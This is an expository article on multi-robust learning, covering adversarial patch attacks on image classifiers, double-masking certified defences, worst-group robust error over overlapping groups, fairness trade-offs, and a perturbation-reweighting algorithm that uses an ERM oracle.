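# Multi-robustness: keeping a classifier accurate under attack for every group in an overlapping family

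## Attacks on classifiers, robust error and groups

Multi-robustness is a goal for training classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph and return a label such as "stop sign". A classifier meets the goal if it stays accurate under attack for every group of inputs on a given list, not just on average over all inputs. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2024) introduced the goal in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, along with an algorithm that achieves a version of it. The idea draws on research into inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. It also draws on research, which grew out of work on fairness, into predictors that are accurate overall but inaccurate for some part of the population.

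### Adversarial examples and robust loss

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, sometimes almost imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described neural networks that gave wrong answers to such inputs with high confidence, and noted that the same inputs tend to fool networks with other architectures and training data. It also gave a fast way to produce adversarial examples and used them as extra training data. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, are still vulnerable. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) reports that training such a model against particular attacks is expensive and often fails to protect it against other kinds. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that works on several of these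 models through the image encoder alone.

Any proof about attacks must specify what the attacker may do. The perturbation set U(x) contains the altered versions of an input x that the attacker may present, and k is the largest size of U(x) over all inputs. The robust loss on x is 1 if the classifier is wrong on at least one member of U(x), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose x is a photograph of a sign with a speed limit of 100, and U(x) contains the original photograph and three copies, each with a small sticker in a different place. The classifier reads "100" on the original and two of the copies, but "120" on the third copy. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) produced this switch with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. By the ordinary standard, which counts only the original photograph, the classifier has made no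 mistake. Its robust loss is still 1, because the attacker chooses the version and needs only one that the classifier misreads.

Robust error is the average of the robust loss over many inputs. Two classifiers that make the same number of mistakes can have very different robust errors. Suppose there are ten photographs with four altered versions each. A classifier that fails on all four versions of one photograph has a robust error of 10%, while one that fails on a single version of four different photographs has a robust error of 40%. Both make four mistakes. So a learner that minimises mistakes over all the altered versions may not find the classifier with the lowest robust error.

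### What the learner has to work with

A learner picks a classifier from a hypothesis class H, which is a fixed set of classifiers. H also serves as the standard against which the learner's choice is compared. When inputs are single numbers, a simple class is the set of thresholds, where each classifier has a cut-off and outputs "yes" for every number at or above it. The functions that a given neural network can compute as its weights vary form a far richer class.

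The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this richness. It is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of "yes" and "no". Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either answer, but no threshold gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger. A class with a higher VC dimension needs more training examples before training error is a reliable guide to error on new data.

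Empirical risk minimization, or ERM, means choosing the classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. An ERM oracle is a routine that does this for any data and any weights on the examples. Theorists treat it as a black box and count how often an algorithm calls it. Trying every cut-off implements the oracle for thresholds. Ordinary training is used as a substitute for neural networks, but it isn't guaranteed to find the minimum.

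A learning problem is realizable if some classifier in H has zero robust error. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such classifier, so the learner can only be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best classifier in H. Most of the difficulty in what follows comes from the agnostic setting.

Some algorithms return a list of classifiers, which can be used as a mixture or a majority vote. A mixture draws one classifier at random for each prediction. A majority vote runs all of them and outputs the most common label, so it always gives the same answer for the same image. If three classifiers each fail on a different version of the speed-limit sign, an attacker who must choose an image before the draw fools the mixture one time in three, while the majority vote is right on every version. If two of the three fail on the same version, that version fools the mixture two times in three and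 the majority vote every time.

Omar Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), gives one reason why votes are used in this field. Any class H of finite VC dimension can be learned robustly, but for some classes and perturbation sets this requires a rule that may return a classifier outside H, such as a vote among its members. Such a rule sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. When k is finite, a rule that returns a member of H can in principle learn robustly, because given enough data, the member with the lowest robust training loss will do nearly as well on new inputs. However, an ERM oracle does not minimise robust loss, and Ahmadi and colleagues, who assume nothing stronger than such an oracle, also use a vote.

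### Patches and double masking

Their running example is the patch attack, in which the attacker can set every pixel in one region, anywhere in the image. An attacker can do this to a real object with a printed sticker. In the traffic-sign experiments of Saxena and colleagues, the smaller images are 32 by 32 pixels and the patch is 5 by 5. With 256 levels in each of three colour channels, there are 256^75 possible patch designs, or about 10^180, for each of 784 positions. The number of designs grows exponentially with the area of the patch, and no learner can go through them one at a time.

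*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this problem by blanking out parts of the image with masks, which are squares of zeroed pixels. If a mask covers the whole patch, the patch's design has no effect, because the attacked image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask.

The defence also needs few masks. Along one side of a 32-pixel image, six masks of width 9 are enough, starting at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23. Any patch of width 5 starts at the same pixel as one of these masks or at most 4 pixels after it, so that mask covers the patch's full width. Using six positions along each side gives 36 masks, at least one of which covers the whole patch.

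The defender does not know which one, though, and the attacker may be able to steer the classifier's answer under all the others. Double masking deals with this in two rounds:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, note the majority label and go through the masks that gave a different one. Leave such a mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If all these results agree, return their label. If they do not, discard this mask and try the next.
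3. If no mask passes the test, return the majority label from the first round.

Suppose the underlying classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness, and they prove that the procedure then returns the right label despite any patch of the given size. Let M be the mask that covers the patch. The classifier gives the right label under M, because M hides the patch, so if the first round is unanimous, its label is right. The second round can't return a wrong label, because that would require a mask whose label stays wrong under every second mask, and adding M gives the right label. If neither round returns a label, the procedure returns the majority label from the first round. If that label were wrong, M's label would have differed from the majority, and since M gives the right label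 with every second mask, the second round would already have returned the right label.

Correctness on a finite list of masked images therefore implies robustness to an enormous number of patches. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, including the 36 that pair a mask with itself. Using a separate mask for each of the 784 patch positions would still give only 307,720 pairs. The number of pairs grows no faster than the fourth power of the image's side length, which is what "polynomially many" means here.

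Ahmadi and colleagues accordingly let U(x) be the set of masked images, so k is 666 in this example. These images stand in for the patches; no attacker would present them. If the underlying classifier's robust loss on them is 0, the classifier with double masking is safe on that input. The defended classifier's robust error against patches is therefore never higher than the underlying classifier's robust error on the masks. However, the underlying classifier may fail on some pair of masks even when no patch would defeat the defence.

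A finite k matters because the number of rounds and of training examples in their theorems grows with powers of the logarithm of k. The logarithm of 666 is about 6.5. Two patches at once would call for combinations of up to four different masks. There are 66,711 of these, but the logarithm of that number is only about 11.1. (The oracle still has to process every masked image, so the computing cost rises with k itself.)

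### Where patch defences stand

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% of them against any square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The best earlier defence in the comparison certified 26.0%. Certifying an image means checking the prediction under every pair of masks against the true label, so the percentage is a lower bound on accuracy against all patches of that size, including those of an attacker who knows the defence in full. More than a third of the images failed on at least one pair of masks, which is far from zero robust error. This suggests that the agnostic setting is the realistic one, whereas the guarantee for PatchCleanser's way of training requires the realizable case.

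*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with a single label, and extended it to images with several. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCURE, a more efficient successor, and found that it certified 53.4% of ImageNet images against a patch covering about 2% of the image, and 63.5% against a patch a quarter of that area. They also proved that once a patch has changed the underlying classifier's label, such masking defences cannot certify the attacked image, though they may well recover the right label. Their own method uses up to four masks. Against the smaller patch, it certifies 35.1% of these attacked images and 57.8% of clean images, the latter somewhat less than PatchCURE.

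*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 75.5% for the 2% patch, with a single round of masks. It is unclear whether this figure is comparable with the others. The paper's theorems establish that enough masks cover the patch wherever it is, but not that counting the labels afterwards recovers the right one. An attacker who can influence the labels from the remaining masks might make a wrong label occur just as often as the right one.

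Other researchers aim only to detect attacks, which is easier than recovering the correct label. Before the improvements in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), leading detection methods still failed to certify about one ImageNet image in four. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences for object detectors, which must also locate objects in the image, and found that attacks adapted to a defence can overcome much of its protection.

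On traffic signs, PatchCleanser with an ordinarily trained classifier certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images, depending on the network. It certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. Saxena and colleagues traced the failure to masks over the middle of the sign. In the smaller network, a single mask near the border gave an error rate of about 3%, but one over the centre gave 50–59%, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. Training on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks raised the overall certified share to 53.5% and 60.0% for the two networks.

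### Groups, and why they need a promise of their own

In multi-robustness, a group is a part of the inputs for which somebody wants a separate assurance, such as speed-limit signs. Formally, it is a set of inputs that can be defined without reference to the label, and its group robust error is the average robust loss over its members. A group may consist of photographs of people from one demographic group, images of one type of object (Ahmadi and colleagues mention stop signs and fire hydrants), or adjacent frames in a video.

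Groups like these routinely overlap. A photograph of a seventy-year-old woman belongs to both the group of women and the group of older people, and a designer may also care about older women as a group. An image of a stop sign at night belongs to the group of stop signs and the group of night scenes. Frames 1 to 30 of a video share 29 frames with frames 2 to 31. Dividing the inputs into disjoint groups would avoid the overlap, but the number of groups multiplies with every attribute, and many would contain very few examples.

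The classifier makes predictions without access to group membership. For demographic groups, there is often a legal or moral objection to using membership in the decision. When the groups are types of object, such as stop signs, a system that could reliably identify an image's group would already have solved the original problem.

Ahmadi and colleagues give two motives for wanting low robust error on every group. The first is to prevent an attacker from singling out a demographic group for harm. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and has a robust error of 20%, while everyone else has 1%. The average is low, just under 2%, but that is the success rate of an attacker who picks targets at random. An attacker who wants to harm the group will target only its members and succeed on one in five.

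The second motive applies even when the attack targets nobody in particular. Ahmadi and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose camera feed is attacked frame by frame. An average robust error of 1% could be harmless if the vulnerable frames are scattered through the drive, since the car would still classify the frames on either side correctly. But in ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second, 1% is 180 frames, and if those are adjacent, the car misreads the road for six seconds. A bound on the average error doesn't limit such clusters, but we can limit them by treating each short stretch of frames as a group and requiring the worst group's robust error to be about as low as any single classifier in H can make it.

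## What the objective promises and what it leaves out

Ahmadi and colleagues define three versions of multi-robustness, which differ in strength. None of them covers groups outside the family, and one difficult group can weaken the guarantee for all the others.

### The definitions

Call the groups G_1 to G_g, and write |G_j| for the number of examples in group G_j. The group robust error of a classifier h on G_j is the average robust loss over the group's members:

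R_j(h) = (1/|G_j|) · Σ max 1[h(z) ≠ y]

The sum runs over the examples (x, y) in G_j, where y is the correct label for x, and the maximum runs over the altered versions z in U(x). The term 1[h(z) ≠ y] is 1 if h mislabels z and 0 otherwise. If a group has 200 images and an attacker can fool h on 12 of them, the group robust error is 6%. For a population, R_j(h) is the probability of a robust error given that x belongs to G_j.

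The worst-group optimum is the lowest value that a single classifier in H can achieve for its highest group robust error:

OPT_max = min over h in H of [ max over j of R_j(h) ]

A predictor is multi-robust if its error on every group is at most this optimum plus a small allowance ε:

max over j of R_j(h) ≤ OPT_max + ε

If OPT_max is 6% and ε is one percentage point, every group's robust error must be 7% or less. The predictor doesn't have to belong to H, so a majority vote qualifies if it meets the limit.

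A predictor is β-multi-robust if it meets a looser limit:

max over j of R_j(h) ≤ β(OPT_max + ε)

With β = 2, the limit in the same example is 14%. Ahmadi and colleagues prove this version for a single deterministic predictor. It rules nothing out when OPT_max is 50% or more, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Their third definition applies to a list of classifiers h_1 to h_T, and they call it multi-robustness on average:

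max over j of [ (1/T) · Σ R_j(h_t) ] ≤ OPT_max + ε

The objective here averages each group's robust error over the list of classifiers, then takes the maximum over groups, so a classifier may do badly on one group if others in the list make up for it. Suppose h_1 has a robust error of 0% on group A and 10% on group B, and h_2 has the reverse. Each has a highest group error of 10%, but a mixture that draws one of them with equal probability has an expected error of 5% on both groups. This holds even if the attacker sees which classifier was drawn before choosing an altered version, because R_j is already computed with the worst version for each classifier.

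If H contains only h_1 and h_2, OPT_max is 10%, so the mixture beats the benchmark. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) study the same kind of goal for ordinary error, without an attacker. Their benchmark also includes mixtures, so in this example it would be 5%, which is harder to match.

Ahmadi and colleagues state their definitions for disjoint groups and extend them to overlapping groups by giving each group its own copy of every member. A classifier that fails on one copy of an image fails on all of them, so copying does not change any group's error.

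### The average and the worst group can disagree

Suppose that of 1,000 images, 800 belong only to group A, 100 only to group B, and 100 to both. The table shows how many robust errors two classifiers, f and h, make on each part.

| | A only (800) | B only (100) | Both (100) | All images (1,000) | Group A (900) | Group B (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 8 | 30 | 12 | 50 (5%) | 20 (2.2%) | 42 (21%) |
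| h | 48 | 6 | 6 | 60 (6%) | 54 (6%) | 12 (6%) |

The classifier f has a lower average robust error than h, 5% against 6%, but its highest group error is 21%, compared with 6% for h. If H contains only these two classifiers, OPT_max is 6%, so f is multi-robust only if ε is at least 15 percentage points.

f has the lower average error because 80% of the images lie outside B. Switching from f to h prevents 30 errors in B but causes 40 elsewhere.

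One could instead train a separate classifier for each group, and use f for A and h for B. Then an image in both groups gets two predictions, and the error rates on A and B don't determine which one to use. If A's classifier takes priority, B's error is 9%, because f makes 12 errors on the shared images and h makes 6 on the rest of B. If B's classifier takes priority, the errors are 6% on B and 1.6% on A. The second rule is better here, but finding that out requires checking the shared images separately, and with many groups there are many such overlaps.

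Rothblum and Yona (2021) point out in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* that the difficulty disappears when groups are disjoint, since each group can have its own best classifier. Even then, the system needs to know group membership, and Diana and colleagues note that using protected attributes in predictions is illegal in areas such as credit and insurance. A few months later, in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) added that a single classifier can use data from related groups to make up for a shortage of examples from one group.

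### Intersections and fairness gerrymandering

In the example, h has an error of 6% on the images that belong to both groups, but the limits on A and B do not ensure this. Consider a classifier q that makes 42 errors on images in A only, none on images in B only, and 12 on images in both. Its error is 6% on A (54 out of 900) and 6% on B (12 out of 200), but 12% on the intersection. Because q makes 54 errors overall, six fewer than h, using overall error to break the tie between them would favor q, even though it is worse on the intersection.

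A classifier with 6% error on both groups can have at most 12% error on the intersection, because it makes only 12 errors on B and the intersection has 100 images. In general, dividing a group's error limit by a part's share of the group gives the limit for that part. The intersection is half of B, so its limit is twice B's. If only 12 images belonged to both groups, a classifier could fail on all of them and still meet both groups' limits.

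Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They imagine a population split evenly and independently by race (black or white) and gender (male or female), and a classifier that gives a positive answer only to black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive answer, but no black women or white men do. The same can happen with attacks. If an attacker can fool a classifier on every photograph of a black woman or a white man and on no others, the robust error is 50% for each race and each gender, but 100% for black women and for white men.

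Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme patterns when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 overview, cites later evidence that common fairness methods often pass tests on single attributes but fail on combinations of them. Such combinations can also matter under attack. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024), which studied a type of image model, found that old women were the least protected of its age and gender groups.

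Adding the intersection to the family fixes this. With A, B and their intersection as groups, the highest group error is 21% for f, 12% for q and 6% for h, so only h is optimal.

But adding a group can weaken the guarantee for the others, because OPT_max is then a maximum over more groups, so it can rise but never fall. Suppose H contains only f and q. When the family is A and B, OPT_max is 6%, achieved by q. Adding their intersection raises OPT_max to 12%, although q is still the best choice. The intersection now has a guarantee, but A and B have a weaker one, even though q performs on them exactly as before.

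Protecting every possible group is therefore useless. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect classifier could be called unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Under multi-robustness, if every input is its own group and every classifier in H makes at least one robust error, OPT_max is 100% and any classifier meets the guarantee.

Kearns and colleagues compromise by protecting every group that some simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. A rule can be a combination of attribute values, and ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 full combinations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even check a given classifier against all the groups in every case for several simple families, including combinations of attributes. In practice, ordinary learning methods can often find the groups that a classifier treats worst. On a data set about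 communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, they used fast regression methods to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of groups.

They also multiply each group's disparity by the group's share of the population, so a large disparity in a tiny group may pass. Group robust error doesn't weight groups by size, so a group of ten images counts as much as one of ten thousand.

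*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need a list of groups. The user chooses some attributes and a size, and the method estimates a model's worst performance over all subpopulations of that size that the attributes can define. If the attributes are membership in A and membership in B, and the size is a tenth of the images, the worst subpopulation for q is the intersection, at 12%. For f it is the images in B but not A, at 30%, a group that even the family of three left out. The method evaluates a finished model but does not train one.

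Whoever chooses the family also has some power to abuse it. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker who wants to discriminate could delete the features that define a group, or choose an H that contains only classifiers that perform badly on that group. Under multi-robustness, choosing such an H would raise OPT_max and so loosen the limit for every group.

### When one group is hard for every classifier

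Some groups have a high robust error under every classifier. Suppose a group consists of speed-limit signs, of which 60% read "50" and 40% read "30", and one of the masks hides the digits so that all the signs look the same. A classifier must give this masked image a single label. The best choice is "50", which is wrong for every "30" sign, so every classifier, whether in H or not, has a robust error of at least 40% on this group.

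OPT_max is then at least 40%. Suppose some classifier in H has an error of 40% on the speed-limit signs and 1% on every other group. It is multi-robust, but so is a classifier with an error of 40% on every group, including stop signs and fire hydrants. The definition allows choosing the better classifier but gives no reason to prefer it. With β = 2, the limit on each group's error is over 80%.

In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe the same weakness in worst-group training without an attacker. When one group has a much higher unavoidable error than the rest, training may concentrate on that group however poorly the others fare. They propose minimising the highest regret instead. A group's regret is its error minus the lowest error that any classifier in the class can achieve on that group. In the traffic-sign example,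 a 40% error gives a regret of zero on speed-limit signs, where no classifier can do better, but 39 percentage points on stop signs, where 1% is possible, so regret distinguishes the two classifiers.

However, it no longer gives priority to the group with the highest error. Suppose the lowest possible errors are 40% on speed-limit signs and 1% on stop signs, and the choice is between a classifier with errors of 45% and 1% and another with 40% and 7%. The highest regret is 5 points for the first and 6 for the second, so regret favours the first, which is worse for the group already doing worst. (Regret also compares each group with its per-group optimum, a stronger benchmark than OPT_max, and a single classifier may not be able to stay close to it on every group.)

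Diana and colleagues (2021) also minimize the highest group error first. Among the classifiers that achieve this minimum, they look for those with the lowest second-highest error, then the lowest third-highest, and so on. They call this lexicographic fairness, or lexifairness, and it would rule out a 40% error rate on stop signs.

A tiny inaccuracy in the highest group error can change all the errors ranked below it. In an example adapted from Diana and colleagues, one classifier has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% on three groups, and another has errors of 50.2%, 0% and 50%. The first has the lower maximum, so it is the exact solution, and its third-highest error is 0%. If we overestimate the lowest possible maximum by a tenth of a percentage point, an even mixture of the two classifiers, with errors of 50.1%, 25% and 25%, becomes acceptable. Its second-highest error is 25% instead of 50%, but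 its third-highest error is 25% instead of 0%. Diana and colleagues had to account for this instability in their definition before they could prove that their algorithms work.

Their definition would also work with robust loss in place of ordinary error, but the algorithms would then need an oracle that minimises robust loss. Ahmadi and colleagues set out to avoid that assumption.

A simpler option, from the 2020 paper by Diana and colleagues, is to minimise overall error subject to a cap on the highest group error. This would also rule out the classifier that fails on 40% of everything. But it would rank q above h in the earlier example, so a high error on an intersection outside the family can still go undetected.

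### Protecting the worst-off group or equalising errors

Many fairness methods aim for equal error rates across groups. In the 1,000-image example, h meets this aim too, with 6% on both A and B. Suppose another classifier, r, has error rates of 3% on A and 6% on B. It is better than h for A and no worse for B, but a rule that demands equal error rates would still reject r unless someone added 27 errors on A.

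Diana and colleagues show that minimising the highest group error never leaves any group worse off than equalising errors would. If a classifier has error e on every group, its highest error is e. A classifier that minimises the highest error can't exceed that, so its error on every group is at most e. The argument applies only at the exact optimum, or very close to it. A classifier that is only 2-multi-robust could have 12% error on every group when 6% on every group was possible.

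Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the needless harm to better-off groups "levelling down", a term from moral philosophy. They borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a government makes access to public housing equal by abolishing public housing. They argue that levelling down can rarely be justified in machine learning, especially where accuracy matters in itself, as in medicine. The objection seems to me at least as strong for classifiers under attack, since extra errors on A would help A's attackers without helping B.

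Multi-robustness limits the attacker's success rate on each group but not the gap between groups, and there are arguments for equal error rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King hold that fairness requires caring equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. Unequal errors may also have bad effects, such as stigma. Equal error rates under attack also mean that an attacker gains nothing by singling out a group. If the rates are 3% on group A and 6% on group B, an attack on a member of B is twice as likely to succeed.

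Others object that the worst-group criterion does not account for how much accuracy everyone else loses. Replacing f with h adds ten errors overall, which may be acceptable because it cuts B's error from 21% to 6%. But the criterion also ranks a classifier with 188 errors on A and 41 on B above f, because its highest group error is 20.9%, slightly below f's 21%. That classifier makes one fewer error on B than f does and 168 more on A.

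Philosophers have made similar complaints about John Rawls's difference principle, which favours arrangements that do the most for the least advantaged. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) cites Robert Nozick's objection that Rawls is too averse to risk and John Harsanyi's objection that Rawls's theory is unsuitable as a basis for morality. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) adds that a criterion based only on the minimum violates the Pareto principle, which counts a change as an improvement if it helps some and harms nobody, and this is why the worst-group criterion ranks r no higher than h.

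*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes two alternatives that avoid some of these problems. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worst-off group but still counts the others. If each error on B counts w times as much as an error elsewhere, h beats f whenever w is above 4/3, while the classifier with 188 errors on A can beat f only if w is above 139. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a fixed standard. If the standard is a maximum error of 10%, h meets it and f does not. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend such minimum standards because they give developers a reason to improve results for groups below the standard without giving them a reason to worsen results for groups above it. But a fixed standard may be impossible to meet, as 10% would be for the speed-limit signs, whereas some classifier in H can always achieve OPT_max or come arbitrarily close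 to it.

Which view is right probably depends on what the groups are. For demographic groups, a history of disadvantage may matter as well as the error rate, and group robust error does not measure that history. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged ones. Stop signs and stretches of video have no claim to equal treatment, so the case for limiting the worst group's error rests on safety, and equalising errors by adding mistakes would make no sense.

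### Other ideas with similar names

"Group robustness" usually means low error on the worst group, with no attacker involved. *ProME* (2026) uses the term this way, for models that must handle changes in the mix of groups after training. In the notation above, this is the case where U(x) contains only x.

"Multigroup robustness" concerns attacks on the training data. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, ask that corrupted data about one group should not spoil predictions for another. Let p be the predictor that an algorithm learns from the original data and p′ the one it learns from the corrupted data. For every group C, the definition requires, with high probability,

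|E[(p(x) − p′(x)) · 1(x ∈ C)]| ≤ (amount of change to C's data)/n + ε

where n is the number of original training examples. The amount of change includes the net change in the number of positive labels and the number of examples that someone has added or removed. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them from C. If someone changes 50 of C's labels from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is 0.5% plus ε. Since C makes up a tenth of the population, its average prediction may move by 5 percentage points plus ten times ε. If the corruption is entirely outside C, only the allowance for ε remains. The limit applies to the group's average prediction, so predictions for individual members may change more.

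Ordinary ERM can fail this test badly. Suppose H contains one classifier that always predicts 1 and another that always predicts 0, and 501 of 1,000 training labels are 1. ERM returns the first classifier. If someone flips two labels from 1 to 0, ERM returns the second, and the prediction changes for every member of every group. Hu and colleagues fix this by adjusting the predictor after training, and in their experiments on census data this gave protection without reducing accuracy.

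Neither property implies the other. An algorithm that returns the same classifier whatever its training data is multigroup robust in their sense, but an attacker might be able to fool that classifier on every member of some group. Conversely, an algorithm can produce a multi-robust classifier, which withstands altered inputs at prediction time, and still fail if a few training labels are corrupted.

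Efforts to help the worst group can make corrupted training data more dangerous. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, studied methods that try to identify minority examples without using group labels and give them more weight. These methods also gave more weight to examples an attacker had planted, and in one case the attack's success rate rose from 0% to over 97%. Defences that remove suspicious examples also removed minority examples, and in one case accuracy on the worst group fell from 55% to 41%.

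Multi-robustness also differs from robustness to several types of attack, such as patches, faint changes to every pixel and rotations. Robustness to several types requires a larger U(x), containing the altered versions from every type, and does not involve groups. A classifier that withstands all three types on average may still fail for one group, and one that is multi-robust against patches may have no protection against rotations.

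## Reweighting perturbations so that an ordinary learner becomes robust

If the family contains a single group that includes every input, a multi-robust classifier is one whose robust error is close to OPT, the lowest robust error in H. Ahmadi and colleagues solve this case first and later use the solution as a subroutine for many groups. Their only tool is an ERM oracle, which minimises weighted mistakes regardless of which ones belong to the same image. Robustness therefore has to come from the data and weights that the algorithm passes to the oracle.

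### Why adding the altered versions is not enough

The obvious approach is to add every altered version of every training example to the data, with the correct label, and call the oracle once. Xiang and colleagues trained PatchCleanser's classifier roughly this way, on images with pairs of masks at random positions. In the realizable case this works on the training data, because some classifier in H makes no mistakes on the enlarged data, so the oracle must return one that makes none.

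In the agnostic case it can fail badly. Ahmadi and colleagues show this with threshold classifiers. Take ten "yes" examples at position 1 and ten "no" examples at position −1, and let the attacker present ten altered versions of each. The 200 versions lie at three positions:

| Position | "No" versions | "Yes" versions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 90 (all ten versions of nine examples) | none |
| 0 | 10 (all ten versions of one example) | 9 (one version each of nine examples) |
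| 0.75 | none | 91 (all the rest) |

A low cut-off, between −0.75 and 0, gives "yes" at position 0 and makes ten mistakes. A high cut-off, between 0 and 0.75, gives "no" there and makes nine. Any other cut-off makes at least 100 mistakes, so the oracle returns a high one. But its nine mistakes fall on nine different examples, so its robust error is 9/20, or 45%. The low cut-off's ten mistakes all fall on one example, so its robust error is only 1/20, or 5%.

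With n examples of each label and n versions of each example, the same construction makes plain ERM's robust error n − 1 times that of the best classifier. The ratio can't be much larger, because plain ERM's robust error on the training data is at most k times the optimum, where k is the number of versions of each example. Plain ERM makes no more mistakes across all the versions than the best robust classifier does. The best robust classifier makes at most k mistakes on each example where it fails, and each of plain ERM's robust failures takes at least one mistake. With the 666 masked images from the patch example, the bound exceeds 100%, and is therefore useless, once the optimum exceeds 0.15%.

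### The algorithm

The remedy comes from Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*. They had in mind cases such as a manager who adjusts an employee's recorded hours to influence a program that awards bonuses. Their algorithm calls the oracle many times and changes the weights between calls:

1. Give every altered version of every training example a weight of 1.
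2. Within each example, divide the weights by their sum, so that its versions have shares that add up to 1.
3. Call the ERM oracle on all the versions, weighted by these shares. Call the result h_t, where t is the number of the round.
4. Multiply the weight of every version that h_t mislabels by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number. Leave the other weights alone.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after T rounds with a list of classifiers h_1 to h_T.

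(In the pseudocode that Ahmadi and colleagues print, step 2 uses the weights from one round too early. Their proof uses the current ones.)

On the threshold example with η = 0.1, the algorithm takes two rounds to correct the oracle's choice. Nine "yes" examples have a version at position 0. The table gives that version's share of the weight in each of these examples, and the weighted error of the two kinds of cut-off.

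| Round | Share of the version at 0 | High cut-off | Low cut-off | Oracle returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% | high |
| 2 | 10.9% | 4.9% | 5.0% | high |
| 3 and later | 11.9% | 5.3% | 5.0% | low |

In the first two rounds, the high cut-off mislabels one version of each of the nine examples, and those versions gain weight relative to the other versions of the same example. By round 3, the high cut-off has a higher weighted error than the low one, so the oracle switches to the low cut-off. The low cut-off mislabels all ten versions of its one bad example, so their weights rise together and their shares stay the same. The oracle therefore keeps choosing it. From the fifth round on, low cut-offs form a majority of the list, and a majority vote has the optimal robust error of 5%.

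Step 2 is essential here because it normalises the weights within each example, so an example that no classifier can get right never counts for more than one example. If we instead divided all 200 weights by one overall sum, as ordinary boosting does, the ten versions of the hopeless example would gain weight relative to everything else each time the oracle returned a low cut-off, and the next call would return a high one. (Boosting methods train a series of classifiers and give more weight to earlier mistakes.) After the first round the two would alternate, high cut-offs would always outnumber low ones, and the majority vote would have a robust error of 45% however long the algorithm ran.

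Many training routines don't accept weights, but this is a minor obstacle. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026), which studies a different learning problem, shows how to solve a weighted problem approximately with one unweighted ERM call on a synthetic data set. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the data and the weights.

### Training as a game

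Feige and colleagues derived the algorithm from a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner chooses a mixture Q of classifiers from H. The attacker chooses, for each training example x, a distribution P_x over its altered versions. If there are m training examples, the score is

(1/m) · Σ Pr[h(z) ≠ y]

where the sum runs over the examples, the classifier h comes from Q and the version z comes from P_x. The learner wants a low score and the attacker a high one. The attacker can pick a version of every example but can't pick the examples, and step 2 of the algorithm enforces exactly this restriction.

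By the minimax theorem, a basic result about zero-sum games, the score under best play is the same whichever player commits to a strategy first. This score is the value of the game. OPT_S denotes the lowest robust error that a classifier in H achieves on the training data. The value is at most OPT_S, since the learner can commit to a single classifier. It can be lower when the learner mixes classifiers. For example, the mixture of the three classifiers that each misread a different version of the speed-limit sign fails only one time in three.

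In the algorithm, the weights act as the attacker's strategy and shift toward versions that recent classifiers misclassified. The oracle then supplies the learner's best reply. Robust loss is hard for an ordinary learner to minimise because it involves a maximum over versions that changes with the classifier. Once the attacker's distributions are fixed, the loss becomes a weighted count of mistakes, which is what an ERM oracle minimises. Against a fixed attacker, no mixture of classifiers can beat the best single one, so the oracle's single classifier is an optimal reply.

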